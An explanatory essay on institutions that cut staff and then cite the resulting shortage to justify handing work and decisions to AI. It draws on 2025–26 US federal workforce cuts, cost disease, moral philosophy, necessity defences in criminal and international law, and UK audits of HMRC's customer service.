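# Self-created necessity as a justification for handing decisions to AI

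## The pattern, and how to tell it from an ordinary shortage

An institution relies on self-created necessity when it justifies an action by citing a need that its own earlier choices created. In automation, this happens when a government office or a company cuts its staff, service gets worse, and managers then cite the staff shortage as the reason to hand work, and sometimes decisions, to artificial intelligence (AI). This raises separate questions about how often it happens, whether such a need can justify the handover, and whether anyone can later return the work to people.

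A senior American official made the argument in August 2025. Gregory Barbaccia, then chief information officer of the US federal government, told an interviewer that AI was "the number one thing" that would help with staffing shortages. More than 148,000 civil servants had left since January, according to Government Executive's *Trump administration hopes AI can mitigate staffing losses, federal CIO says*, while the administration Barbaccia served was shrinking the government through layoffs and voluntary departures. He spoke of working "in an environment of lean staffing". An environment is something one finds, and for Barbaccia personally that was fair enough, since a technology chief does not decide how many people the tax office employs. The administration as a whole did decide it. (Barbaccia has since left the post. Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026), in *Greg Barbaccia to return to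 Palantir after leaving government*, reported his move back to the data-analytics company he came from.)

### The sequence

The pattern has six steps. First, an institution cuts its human capacity, meaning the trained people, working knowledge and supervision that let it do a task without AI. Service worsens, and managers present the shortage as a given. They offer AI as the remedy, then book the expected saving by writing the next budget and staffing plan as if the system already did the work. Capacity then falls again.

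A single staff cut turns into a series when an office books the saving from a new system before seeing its results. In an invented example, an office receives 1,000 cases a week and has 100 caseworkers who each close ten. It lets 20 of them go, and the backlog starts growing by 200 cases a week. It then buys a system that should close 300 cases a week. With that help, 70 caseworkers would be enough, so the office lets another ten go. If the system closes only 150, the office handles 850 cases a week and the backlog grows by 150. Had it kept the ten until it saw the results, the backlog would have grown by 50. The new shortage is real, and somebody will propose more AI to relieve it. This process is a ratchet, because each step makes the next easier and the return harder. It isn't inevitable, since the backlog stops growing and the process ends if the system does close 300 cases a week.

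The early steps are easy to document in the federal case. *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* uses the government's own personnel data to show that the federal workforce shrank by about 220,000 employees, nearly 10 percent, between January and November 2025. The report comes from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the cuts. An Education Department unit that handles student loan complaints lost almost two-thirds of its staff and reported a backlog of more than 27,000. The Farm Service Agency lost almost 22 percent of its staff and fell behind on payments and loan applications. The Social Security Administration lost 11 percent.

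Headcounts understate some losses because departing employees take their knowledge with them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 57 percent of the roughly 1,200 employees who left the government's personnel office between December 2024 and March 2026 had served for at least eleven years.

### Four sources of a shortage

An institution can be short of staff because it chose to be, because a legislature imposed its budget, because it cut jobs ahead of an expected change, or because of outside events.

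The executive branch chose to cut the federal workforce in 2025. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) lists presidential directives to restrict hiring and reduce the workforce. Congress kept funding for staff and administration at about the 2024 level, as CBPP points out. The National Science Foundation lost 28 percent of its staff while Congress was considering a 3 percent funding cut.

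Such a choice need not involve dismissals. In November 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, projected 317,000 departures for the year and a net loss of 249,000 people. Departures were about 50% higher than in an average year of President Trump's first term, so about 210,000 people might have left anyway. If agencies would normally have replaced them, the extra departures account for less than half of the net loss, and the hiring restrictions account for the rest. This matters for every later case because, to people inside an organization, a shortage caused by not replacing staff looks much like one caused by difficulty recruiting them.

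Legislatures create shortages by cutting budgets and by adding duties without enough staff to carry them out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Building Talent Capacity for Permitting* describes how three large spending laws on infrastructure, climate and semiconductors raised the workload of permitting offices that already had backlogs. These offices did not create their own need, but the government they belong to arguably did, so whether the need counts as self-created depends on whether the institution is the office or the government.

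An anticipatory cut is a reduction that managers make because they expect automation to replace the work, before it has been shown to do so. It is also a choice, but it rests on a forecast that others can check. *Guidance on Agency RIF and Reorganization Plans*, the instructions for staff reductions that OPM and the White House budget office gave agencies, listed automating routine tasks alongside closing field offices and eliminating non-critical positions, which made the forecast and the cuts parts of the same plan.

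An outside shortage comes from something the institution does not control, such as rising demand or a small pool of recruits. AI now causes some of these shortages. Companies have overwhelmed federal agencies with AI-written responses to market research inquiries, and Wilkinson (2026), in *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*, reports that officials are preparing a government-wide effort to counter these responses.

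Real shortages are often only partly self-created, and then the useful figure is the part of the gap that would remain if the institution had not made cuts. Suppose the invented office above loses its 20 caseworkers in the same month that weekly arrivals rise from 1,000 to 1,100. It is now 300 cases a week short, of which 200 come from the staff cuts and 100 would remain without them.

### Cost disease

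Economists have a well-developed account of how a shortage can arise without anyone choosing it. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) divided the economy into activities where output per hour keeps rising, such as manufacturing, and activities where it can hardly rise because the labour is itself the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour however good the players are. Teaching, policing, nursing and social work are more like playing the quintet than like manufacturing.

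Suppose an hour of work yields a fixed amount *a* in the stagnant sector, and an amount in the progressive sector that starts at *b* and grows at the rate *r*. Wages start at *W* and rise at the rate *r* in both sectors, since workers can move between them. The labour cost of one unit in the progressive sector stays at *W*/*b*, because productivity rises as fast as pay. In the stagnant sector it is *W*e^(*rt*)/*a* after *t* years, which grows without limit. If wages rise 2 percent a year, a service with constant productivity costs 2 percent more each year. This is cost disease. Baumol said "no man and no group should be blamed" for the trend, and used it to explain why reforming mayors kept finding deficits that no amount of honesty or efficiency would close.

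Cost disease is a good defense for an institution accused of creating its own shortage, but it reduces staff slowly. If staff costs rise 2 percent a year, an institution with a level budget takes more than five years to lose a tenth of its staff. US federal agencies lost nearly that share in ten months. Cost disease may explain decades of thin staffing in a benefits office, but it cannot explain a sudden drop in the year of a hiring freeze.

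Advances in AI could make cost disease worse, since productivity gains elsewhere push up the wages that public services must match. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the effects of automation on the European Union's 27 economies. In its main scenario, machines take over an extra 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services. Output grows by 12 percent, but government deficits widen by nearly one percent of value added if public services grow with demand. Cost disease accounts for less than a tenth of a percentage point. Nearly all of the widening comes from taxation, because income moves from labour to capital, which governments tax more lightly. The model holds tax rates fixed. If governments also hold the quantity of services fixed instead of letting it grow with demand, deficits shrink by 1.5 points. Some of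 the budget pressure that a future finance ministry describes as unavoidable would therefore result from a decision about taxes.

Baumol's paper contains a second mechanism, much closer to the ratchet. A city runs fewer buses, some passengers stop riding, and the city responds to the lower demand by cutting more buses. If each bus withdrawn loses enough passengers to justify withdrawing another half a bus, a permanent cut of ten buses eventually grows to twenty. The decline then stops, though possibly at a level nobody would have chosen. Cost disease continues whatever the managers do, but the bus spiral continues only if they respond to each fall in demand with another cut.

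### Five tests

Five questions help to separate self-created necessity from an ordinary shortage:

1. Who made the cut?
2. Did the cut come before the plan to use AI, or after it?
3. What reason did the institution give at the time?
4. Could it have rehired?
5. Did the AI lead to further cuts?

The federal government is a reasonable first test case. The executive cut the workforce, as the directives and the steady funding show, and the plan for AI seems to have come before most of the departures. On 10 February 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was only weeks old, Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, cited an official who had told the *Washington Post* that the ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines". That official was watching DOGE and did not speak for it, so the quotation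 is suggestive at best.

Events at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, are firmer evidence. *Elon Musk's DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) describes an assistant that had been in development for months before DOGE sped up its rollout, from a pilot with about 150 workers in February to about 1,500 in March. Over the same weeks, the agency dismissed more than 1,000 people and lost its in-house technology unit of 90 to 100. One employee rated the chatbot "about as good as an intern". Whatever the motive, the agency lost these staff before the chatbot had shown it could do their work.

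The reasons recorded in early 2025 were about making government smaller and more efficient. A staff shortage could hardly have been one of them, since it did not yet exist in that form. Officials began citing it that summer. Reasons given at the time deserve more weight than reasons given later, when the institution has to explain a queue.

Rehiring was quick at first. The National Nuclear Security Administration reversed 350 dismissals within a day, and Brookings counted 25,747 occasions on which the administration fired people and then took them back, based on news reports and press releases. Later it became harder. By the end of 2025 the Internal Revenue Service had brought in 50 of the roughly 2,200 people it wanted for the coming tax season, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The National Endowment for the Humanities, which had lost two-thirds of its staff, was hiring again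 by March 2026, and NOTUS spoke to one candidate who turned the job down because the situation "just felt really sad". So if an institution waits, a shortage it could easily have fixed by rehiring in February may be genuine by the following winter.

There is little evidence of further cuts and some evidence against them. Bloomberg Government's *A Year After DOGE, Trump Administration Is Quietly Hiring Again* reports that federal job announcements rose 23 percent from February to March 2026, and that the president's budget proposal for 2027 allowed for slightly more staff. One month's rise in announcements is weak evidence, but a budget that plans for growth is hard to reconcile with a cycle of repeated cuts. Basch (2026), in *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year*, reports that the head of OPM, Scott Kupor, has also said AI will not completely replace federal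 workers. On this evidence, the federal government followed the sequence as far as the offer of AI, but a second round of cuts has not appeared in the workforce as a whole.

### Answering, recommending, deciding

Delegation means giving a task or decision to an AI system, and the stakes depend on how much the institution hands over. Some systems answer questions, such as which form a caller should use, and a caller who doubts the answer can ask again. Others make recommendations, such as ranking job applicants or flagging a claim as suspicious, and an official makes the choice. Others make the decision, and the payment stops or the application fails unless somebody objects.

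Barbaccia wanted AI only to collect and arrange the information "that a human needs to make a decision". Rules often depend on the same distinction between supporting a decision and making it. In August 2026, an OPM memo advised agencies that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants is probably not subject to the stricter risk controls (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*).

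Staff shortages weaken this boundary. An official who must approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which brings the system close to making the decisions itself. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, went further and argued against always keeping a person in the loop. He called the practice "untenable", because "we just don't have the resources anymore", and wanted AI agents to do the work and report back. His conditions included minimal privileges for the agents, continuous monitoring and a sound framework for managing risk (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Rojas was talking about IT work, not about who receives farm aid. Still, his department had lost 18 percent of its staff in 2025, and he gave the shortage as a reason to remove the human check, which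 goes beyond asking for help with the workload. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection who spoke at the same event, wanted to keep people in the loop.

### The case for using AI anyway

A farmer waiting for a loan needs an answer this month, whoever caused the queue. Withholding a tool that would shorten the wait hurts the farmer and does nothing to the officials who cut the staff. People also spent hours on agency phone lines before 2025, and a system that answers immediately at any hour may serve them better than the staff who were cut.

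Several critics of the cuts accept much of this. Schneier on Security's *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025) argues that another administration could use the same technology to benefit the public. The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation*, a hostile essay by law professor Michael Karanicolas, grants that AI is attractive to agencies whose duties grow faster than their resources. The tools are also improving quickly, so a forecast that was reckless in early 2025 may since have come true for some tasks.

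How much AI can relieve a staff shortage is an empirical question. An official at the State Department estimates that its chatbot saves each user about two hours a week. That is 5 percent of a forty-hour week, which would make up for a little under half of a 10 percent loss of staff. Agents that carry out whole tasks could save more. *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026), published in a technology vendor's magazine, FedTech, credits AI with real gains against health-care fraud. Those gains came in a "war room" where lawyers and investigators spent hours on the riskiest cases, and a broad cut removes that kind of staff.

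The defence is weakest here because the staff cut that creates the need for AI may also make the AI work less well. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who served in the Biden administration, told Government Executive that AI works in public services when employees drive its introduction, and fails when an agency dismisses its experts and tries to replace their knowledge. Karanicolas adds that an agency without experts will struggle to notice when its AI goes wrong.

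The defenders' argument supports using AI on today's queue, but it gives no reason to count the savings before they happen or to stop recruiting. An agency can recruit while it adopts AI. Bracken (2026) reports in *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* that in November 2026 a technology unit at the Treasury, a department that had lost a fifth of its staff, was hiring IT specialists while it spread AI through its offices.

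## Whether a need one has created can justify anything

Suppose a benefits agency employs 1,000 claims examiners who each decide 20 claims a week, just enough for the 20,000 claims that arrive. It dismisses 300 of them. The backlog grows by 6,000 claims a week, so after half a year 156,000 people are in the queue and a new claim waits eleven weeks. The managers propose an AI system that would stop the queue growing by deciding 6,000 claims a week by itself. Examiners wrongly refuse 2 percent of claims and the system wrongly refuses 5 percent, so it would make 180 more wrongful refusals a week than the dismissed examiners would have. The agency has promised every claimant a decision by a trained person. Recruiting and training 300 replacements would take eighteen months.

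The extra errors and the broken promise need justifying. If the system were as accurate as the examiners and using it broke no promise, the managers could defend it on its merits, no matter who caused the queue.

The managers argue that the agency should use the AI system because claimants should not wait months for a decision, and without the system they will. Both premises are true, but the managers made the second one true. Philosophers and lawyers have debated such reasoning for decades, but their cases involve kidnapping, broken promises, arson and national default, so applying their views to a benefits agency means extending them.

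### The kidnapper's argument

Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, considered an argument for paying a ransom: children should be with their parents, and this kidnapper will not return this child unless the parents pay, so the parents should pay. A family friend could make this argument without embarrassment. When the kidnapper makes it to the parents, the premises are still true and the conclusion still follows, but he discredits himself because the child is missing only through his own choice.

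Cohen's real target was the 1988 tax cut in which Nigel Lawson, Britain's finance minister, lowered the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent. Defenders of the cut argued that talented people would produce less at the higher rate and that the poor would suffer as a result. Cohen imagined a rich person making this argument to a poor person, who could ask why the rich person would work less. An economist making the same argument would not have to answer that question.

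Cohen drew what he called the interpersonal test from such cases. An argument gives a policy a comprehensive justification only if any member of society could use it to justify the policy to any other. The argument fails if the people whose behaviour it relies on cannot justify that behaviour. Cohen still thought that parents were often right to pay. He also accepted that a speaker might have a good answer when asked to justify their behaviour.

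So a claimants' association could easily argue for the AI system, while the director who dismissed the examiners would have to explain the dismissals. The director might have a good explanation if the legislature had cut the budget by 30 percent, but having expected software to do the work is an explanation only if that forecast was reasonable. A director with no good explanation may still be right to switch the system on for the claimants' sake, but cannot present the queue as bad luck.

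The comparison is unfair to the agency in one respect, because a kidnapper can release the child at any moment, whereas the agency cannot produce 300 trained examiners overnight. For the first eighteen months, the managers' premise is true because of a past choice, and reversing that choice would not shorten the queue in that time. The comparison becomes fairer if the agency never starts recruiting, since the shortage after eighteen months then continues because it is still choosing not to recruit. Cohen remarked that the further back one traces the limits on a decision, the more one finds "open possibilities that were closed by human choice".

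### A promise one can no longer keep

The agency's promise raises a different problem, because the agency no longer has the staff to keep it. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued against this in 1984 with the following example. Adam promises at noon to meet Brown at six. At five he goes to a film at a cinema 65 minutes away from the meeting place, and from then on he cannot arrive on time. If "ought" implies "can", Adam no longer has a duty to meet Brown at six, because he has made himself unable to do so. Sinnott-Armstrong found this absurd. If Adam telephones at six, Brown can naturally tell him that he ought to be there.

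Sinnott-Armstrong proposed instead that "ought" only suggests "can", and only in some conversations. Advice to do the impossible is useless, so people who hear advice assume they can follow it. When "ought" is used to blame someone, it has a different purpose and doesn't suggest "can".

This is a minority position. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), who include Sinnott-Armstrong, list him among "a few contrarians" against a tradition that includes Kant and Sidgwick. Vranas (2007) defends the traditional view in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*. He argues that obligations correspond to reasons for action, reasons correspond to potential actions, and potential actions require both ability and opportunity. He concludes that an agent's duties at a given time include only what the agent can do at that time.

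*‘Ought Implies Can’* objects to the conversational account, arguing that speakers cannot always, if ever, cancel the suggestion that someone who ought to do something can do it. By contrast, someone who says "I ate some of the cake" suggests that some is left, but can cancel the suggestion by adding "in fact, I ate all of it". In experiments, most people ascribe duties to those who cannot fulfil them. This is good evidence about how people use "ought", but weaker evidence about what anyone owes. The dispute is still open, and Bradley (2024) brings to it the idea that the meaning of words like "ought" shifts with context.

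On Sinnott-Armstrong's view, the agency still owes a human decision to each of the 6,000 people a week whose claims go to the machine, and it breaks its promise to every one of them. On Vranas's view, that duty lapses while the examiners are missing. On either view, the agency still has a duty to advertise for examiners, because it can do that today. Defenders of "ought implies can" can also say that Adam did wrong at five o'clock, when he chose the film, and that the agency did wrong on the day it dismissed the examiners. Either way, those who are culpably unable to do what they promised have still done wrong. The two views differ on whether a claimant whom the machine refuses in month six suffers a new wrong or the late effect of an old one.

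### Arson, floods and a drunken drive

The problem is more pressing in criminal law, because courts must decide whether to convict. A person who burns one house to stop a fire from destroying a town has a defence of necessity, also called choice of evils. Legislatures and courts have had to settle whether that defence still applies when the same person started the fire.

Under section 3.02(2) of the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, someone who was reckless or negligent in bringing about the emergency loses the necessity defence against any charge for which that degree of fault is enough to convict. For example, a camper who recklessly starts a forest fire and then burns a farmer's field to stop it spreading loses the defence against a charge of reckless burning but can still use it against a charge of intentional burning.

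Many states are stricter. New York's rule, the most common, denies the defence to anyone who was at fault in causing the emergency, according to DeGirolami's survey, *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils* (2009). Colorado's statute denies it to anyone whose conduct contributed to the emergency at all. The Code's drafters thought such a rule went too far, because a man who speeds to get his pregnant wife to hospital would have no defence. No state that has considered the question gives the defence to anyone who created the emergency on purpose.

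Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, argued that denying the defence is the wrong way to deal with even someone who deliberately creates the need for it. In his example, a man who wants to destroy his enemy's farm starts a forest fire that threatens a town, so that burning the farm as a firebreak becomes the lesser evil. Once the fire is burning, everyone should want him to make the firebreak. Denying him the defence gives him less reason to do so and lets the farm's owner lawfully stop him while the town burns. It would also be odd if he and another person burned the same field side by side and only the other person acted rightly.

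Robinson would therefore keep the defence for the firebreak but punish the man for starting the forest fire, according to his intent when he started it. Since he meant the farm to burn, he is also guilty of intentionally causing it to burn. Robinson gives a milder case too, in which a speeding driver must either hit two pedestrians or swerve into a grocery store. The driver is right to swerve, but is liable for reckless damage because of the speeding.

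Alexander (2011), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, reaches much the same result by judging each act at the time the person does it. Alice hates Ben and wants to flood his farm. She blows up a dam, which sends floodwater towards a town, and then opens a valve that diverts the river away from the town and onto the farm. She is culpable for blowing up the dam but right to open the valve, and neither judgment alters the other. Alexander adds that Alice arguably has a duty to save the town because she endangered it, if she can do so without causing greater harm.

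On both views the agency may use the AI system for as long as the system does less harm than the queue would. On Alexander's, it may even have to. Critics of staff cuts may dislike that conclusion, but the people in the queue need decisions, and the agency is the reason they lack them. Everything else depends on what the managers had in mind when they dismissed the examiners:

- If they wanted to make AI unavoidable, Robinson's reasoning makes them responsible for the extra wrongful refusals as something they brought about on purpose.
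- If someone warned them about the queue and they went ahead anyway, they were reckless.
- If nobody could have foreseen the queue, they have nothing extra to answer for.

Alexander holds that culpability depends on the risks a person believes they are creating and their reasons for creating them, not on how things turn out. Managers who knowingly gambled with claimants' incomes acted wrongly even if the system later proves flawless.

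DeGirolami disagrees with Robinson about what it means to call an act justified. In his main example, adapted from a case he argued as a prosecutor, Joe has been drinking and his girlfriend Jane is bleeding from a head wound. Nobody can find a telephone, so Joe drives her to hospital drunk. Taken alone, the drive is the right thing to do. DeGirolami thinks Joe deserves to have it called justified if he injured Jane by accidentally bumping into her, but not if he stabbed her. A drunken friend who arrives after the stabbing and drives her instead has a better claim to the defence than Joe. DeGirolami also finds Robinson inconsistent, because he looks at the whole story when he punishes the schemer but at a single moment when he approves of the firebreak.

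His own rule covers only people who purposely, knowingly or recklessly committed a criminal act that directly caused the emergency. Even they can overcome it, for instance with evidence that the evil they avoided clearly and substantially outweighed the one they chose. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the conduct was unjustified. Dismissing staff is rarely a crime, so the rule would hardly ever apply to the agency, but its standard for weighing evils is still useful. Without the AI system, the queue would reach 624,000 by the time replacements were ready. The system would make 180 extra wrongful refusals a week, some of which would leave people without an income they are entitled to. The case for deployment is strong on those figures, but it would be much weaker if the queue were short or the error rate were 15 percent.

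### Christopher's bystander

Christopher (2011), in *Permissible Parts in Impermissible Wholes & Impermissible Parts in Permissible Wholes*, found fault with each of the main approaches. He accepted that Robinson's works for the firebreak. It goes wrong, he argued, in a case of self-defence. A points a fake gun at B so that B will draw a real one, and A then shoots B and pleads self-defence. If A's shot is justified, a bystander who knows everything must not stop A, and may only intervene against B, the innocent victim of the trick. Denying A the defence gives the better answer there. (Alexander has a partial way out, since he thinks that killing an innocent person one has duped can be excused at most.)

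The two cases differ in who gains, since the firebreak saves a town and A's shot saves only A. By the same test, the agency's AI system resembles the firebreak if it gets claimants their money sooner, but it resembles the shot if it mainly spares the managers an embarrassing queue or a bill for new staff while claimants bear the errors.

Claire Finkelstein and Leo Katz take a third approach, in which each part of a plan is permissible only if the whole plan is. If the managers cut staff in order to bring in AI, and that plan was wrong, then the deployment is wrong too, however long the queue. They support this by comparing contrived defences with deterrent threats, where a good overall plan may make it permissible to carry out an otherwise wrongful threat. Christopher (2013), in *The Contrived Defense and Deterrent Threat Doctrines*, replied that a single act can belong to both kinds of plan,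 in which case the theory implies that the act is both permissible and wrong. The theory would also worry Robinson in practice, because it leaves the claimants waiting in order to condemn the managers.

Christopher (2017) came to favour denying the defence, arguing in *Exculpation as Inculpation* that the theorists' method of allowing it and punishing the earlier act fails to convict people of a wide variety of offences. His 2011 draft had raised a puzzle about the whole doctrine, however. Someone who gives an enemy a plane ticket in the hope of a crash commits no crime even if the plane goes down, while someone who contrives a defence for a killing does. Both were trying to cause a death and avoid liability, and Christopher found no fully satisfactory explanation of the difference. The agency is closer to the person who gives the ticket, because dismissing examiners and buying software are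 both usually lawful. It needs a moral defence, but unless a statute obliges it to keep human staff, it may never need a legal one.

### When a state pleads necessity

International law is a closer comparison, because the party that pleads necessity is an institution. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body, adopted articles on when states are responsible for breaking their obligations. Under Article 25, a state can plead necessity only if its act was the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and did not seriously impair an essential interest of others. Article 25(2)(b) rules out the plea if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity". The Commission's commentary limits this exclusion to substantial contributions, which avoids Colorado's difficulty with the speeding husband.

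Two cases against Argentina show how hard the rule is to apply. In the 1990s Argentina privatised its gas industry and promised investors that gas companies could set their tariffs in US dollars. In January 2002, after a financial collapse, deadly riots and a default, it abandoned the dollar tariffs. CMS and LG&E, two American energy companies with stakes in Argentine gas firms, brought claims under the same investment treaty. Argentina pleaded necessity in both.

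In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity and awarded CMS $133 million. It found that government policies had contributed significantly to the crisis and that outside shocks did not excuse them. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), another tribunal accepted the plea for the period from December 2001 to late April 2003, saying that the investors had not proved that Argentina helped cause the crisis. Argentina owed nothing for losses during that period, but later had to pay $57 million for losses outside it. One arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both tribunals.

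The tribunals differed partly over the law. The LG&E tribunal relied mainly on an emergency clause in the treaty and used Article 25 as support, while the CMS tribunal read the clause through Article 25. A review committee later criticised the CMS tribunal for confusing the two, but left the damages in place. The tribunals also differed over the burden of proof, which matters a great deal because the causes of a financial crisis are mixed. It would matter in the agency's case too. Claimants seldom have access to staffing plans and internal warnings, so if they have to prove that the dismissals caused the queue, the agency will often win by disclosing little.

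Under the CMS tribunal's approach, an agency that dismissed 30 percent of its examiners could not plead necessity. It might use the AI system anyway, but would have to pay for the harm. The LG&E approach would excuse the agency during the crisis, after which it would again have to keep its promise of a human decision. Both approaches still require the agency's measure to be the only way to meet the need. Overtime, retired examiners on short contracts, or a system that recommends while an examiner decides might each cover part of the dismissed examiners' work, and the agency would have to explain why it rejected these options.

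Under Article 27, a successful plea of necessity does not end the obligation. The state must comply again as soon as necessity no longer prevents it. The article leaves open whether the state must compensate those who suffered losses because of its act.

### How long the permission lasts

Few of these views forbid the deployment. The whole-plan view forbids it if the managers engineered the shortage, and the CMS approach treats it as a breach for which the agency must pay compensation. Cohen, Robinson and Alexander leave room for it while waiting would do more harm. None of them sets an end date, but in this example the time needed to rebuild provides one. For eighteen months the agency could not restore its human capacity. After that, the shortage continues only because the agency did not recruit, so if it renewed its plea it would be relying on an emergency it had prolonged. Whether it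 could have rehired is one of the five tests for a self-created need.

A duty to rebuild follows most directly from the promise, but also from Alexander's point that a person who causes a danger may have to remove it. Robinson's approach and the CMS award support a duty to pay for the harm. In the example, the system would wrongly refuse about 14,000 more people than examiners would over the eighteen months. To compensate them, the agency would need examiners to identify them among everyone the system refused, so a serious promise to compensate would require hiring some examiners well before the eighteen months end.

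These duties would lapse if the system improved enough. Suppose that after a year the system makes fewer errors than the examiners, and claimants agree to release the agency from its promise. The agency would then have a good reason, unrelated to the shortage, to keep the system. The agency would still owe something to the people the system wrongly refused during the first year.

### When one body cuts and another pleads

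In the case discussed so far, the same managers dismissed the examiners and asked for the AI system. But often a legislature cuts the budget, a finance ministry freezes hiring, and an agency head who opposed both has to deal with the queue. Even in the 2025 federal cuts, which the executive branch made itself, Barbaccia was recommending AI for a shortage he had not caused.

Criminal law handles this badly because liability depends on what a particular person did and intended. An agency head who inherits the queue is in the position of Joe's friend, who found Jane already bleeding. On DeGirolami's view and on Robinson's, a person who did not cause the emergency may act on it. The legislators can say they only set a budget and never chose which posts to cut. Both defences may be sound, which would leave 156,000 people with nobody to hold responsible.

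International law avoids this by treating the state as one party. The acts of a legislature or an earlier government count as acts of the state, so Argentina's ministers in 2002 could not escape responsibility by pointing to the policies of the 1990s. This suits a person claiming a government benefit, who has no reason to care which office cut the staff. But it is a poor guide to blame, because it would treat a director who fought the cuts the same as one who proposed them.

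The sensible course is to separate blame from the duty to repair. Blame belongs to people, and depends on what they knew and could have done. The duty to repair belongs to the institution and passes from one set of officials to the next, as its debts and contracts do. Cohen's test can be applied to both people and institutions. The new director can answer the question "why did you dismiss them?" with "I didn't", but the government as a whole cannot give that answer to a claimant who asks the same question.

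An agency head cannot hire 300 examiners without a budget, so if "ought" implies "can", the duty to rebuild the staff falls on the legislature or ministry that controls the funds. The agency head must still do what takes little money: request the posts, tell the legislature and the public where the shortage came from, and refuse to count the AI system's expected savings as grounds for another cut. If the legislature turns down the request, it can no longer say that it only set a budget, because it now knows how the budget affects the queue.

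Criminal cases also differ from the agency's in timing. Joe has minutes to decide, and Alice has only until the water reaches the town. The agency decides again every week, each time with better information about the queue, the error rate and the supply of recruits. It may have been reasonable not to foresee the backlog in the first month. By the sixth month the managers have the figures, so a shortage that began through an innocent mistake can become one they knowingly maintain.

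## Audits of tax and social security offices

Institutions rarely disclose the facts needed to tell whether managers caused a shortage and whether they knowingly kept it going. Public auditors can obtain many of these facts. They can date a staff cut, count the remaining staff, recalculate waiting times from raw call records and compare planned savings with actual savings. Intent is much harder to establish, because staffing figures and queues look much the same whether a manager let a phone line deteriorate to push callers online or ran out of money. Unless somebody wrote the motive down, auditors have only the officials' own account of it.

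Auditors have examined three offices where staff cuts and automation coincided: HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which collects Britain's taxes, and the Social Security Administration and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in the United States.

### HMRC's telephone lines

HMRC has been trying since at least 2012 to get taxpayers to deal with it online. For most of that time, the substitute for its advisers was digital self-service (online accounts, web forms and an app) rather than AI. HMRC added a chatbot in 2020, but this mainly pointed people to the right page of guidance.

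The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported in *Customer service* (2024) that HMRC agreed in 2021 to save £75 million a year on customer service by 2024-25, and that moving people online was a key part of the plan. When inflation squeezed public spending in 2022, the government wanted more savings. Because the government had promised to protect the work of pursuing unpaid tax, HMRC planned to take most of the extra savings from customer service, where the target doubled to £149 million. HMRC judged that this would make it difficult to meet its targets for answering calls and letters.

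Callers to HMRC waited an average of five minutes in 2018-19 and nearly 23 minutes in 2023-24. Advisers answered about two-thirds of attempts to reach them, against a target of 85 percent. HMRC also cut off anyone who had waited 70 minutes, and did this to 43,690 callers in eleven months.

The auditors found HMRC and its customers in a "declining spiral of service pressures and cuts". People whose letters went unanswered might phone to ask about them, which left advisers less time to answer letters. HMRC estimated that 72 percent of calls in 2023-24 were "failure demand", meaning calls that resulted from its own delays and errors, from people chasing progress, or from customers' mistakes. The figure had been 65 percent five years earlier. Poor service increased demand at HMRC, whereas the cuts in Baumol's bus example reduced demand by driving passengers away.

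Staff cuts explain less of the decline than they appear to. The frontline customer-service workforce fell by 9 percent between 2019-20 and 2023-24, from about 20,000 to 18,200. Most of the fall was in a benefits unit that was handing its work to another department, while the personal tax unit lost only 4 percent of its staff. Meanwhile, the number of income taxpayers grew by 10 percent in three years, partly because the government barely raised tax thresholds as earnings rose. Sick leave rose by a third, and HMRC had to recruit or move staff to deal with Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

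Self-service also saved less work than one would expect from the drop in calls. Advisers answered 22 percent fewer calls in 2022-23 than in 2019-20, but each call took 21 percent longer, so total time on calls fell by only 6 percent (0.78 × 1.21 ≈ 0.94). One likely reason for the longer calls is that the easy questions had moved online. The auditors also thought that advisers might have become less efficient, or that callers who finally got through were raising several problems at once. Whatever the reasons, a plan that assumes each call removed saves the time of an average call will overestimate the savings.

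HMRC began 2024-25 needing to cut its frontline workforce by a further 14 percent within the year to stay within its budget. The cut was largely in anticipation of digital improvements that had not yet taken effect. In January 2024 HMRC estimated that it would be 950 people short on average even if every planned improvement worked, and many of the plans were at an early stage. The auditors called the approach "too aggressive" and advised HMRC to plan staff reductions only once digital improvements had taken effect. HMRC had made a similar mistake before. The National Audit Office's *HMRC* describes how it cut the cost of handling personal tax by £257 million between 2010-11 and 2014-15, through substantial staff reductions. Service held up until 2013-14, after which HMRC misjudged the combined effect of its changes and had to reverse some of the cuts.

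By 2023 the shortage had become a reason to send people to the digital services. That summer HMRC closed its helpline for Self Assessment, the system for people who file their own tax returns. The closure lasted three months, came with two working days' notice and freed 350 staff, some of whom cleared backlogs of letters. The National Audit Office wrote that HMRC "felt it had no choice". In March 2024 HMRC announced that it would close the line from April to September every year and open its VAT helpline on only five days a month. It dropped the plan a day later, after critics objected that the online services could not do everything callers needed. The auditors' test of the chatbot supported this objection, as about half the queries they tried would have needed an adviser.

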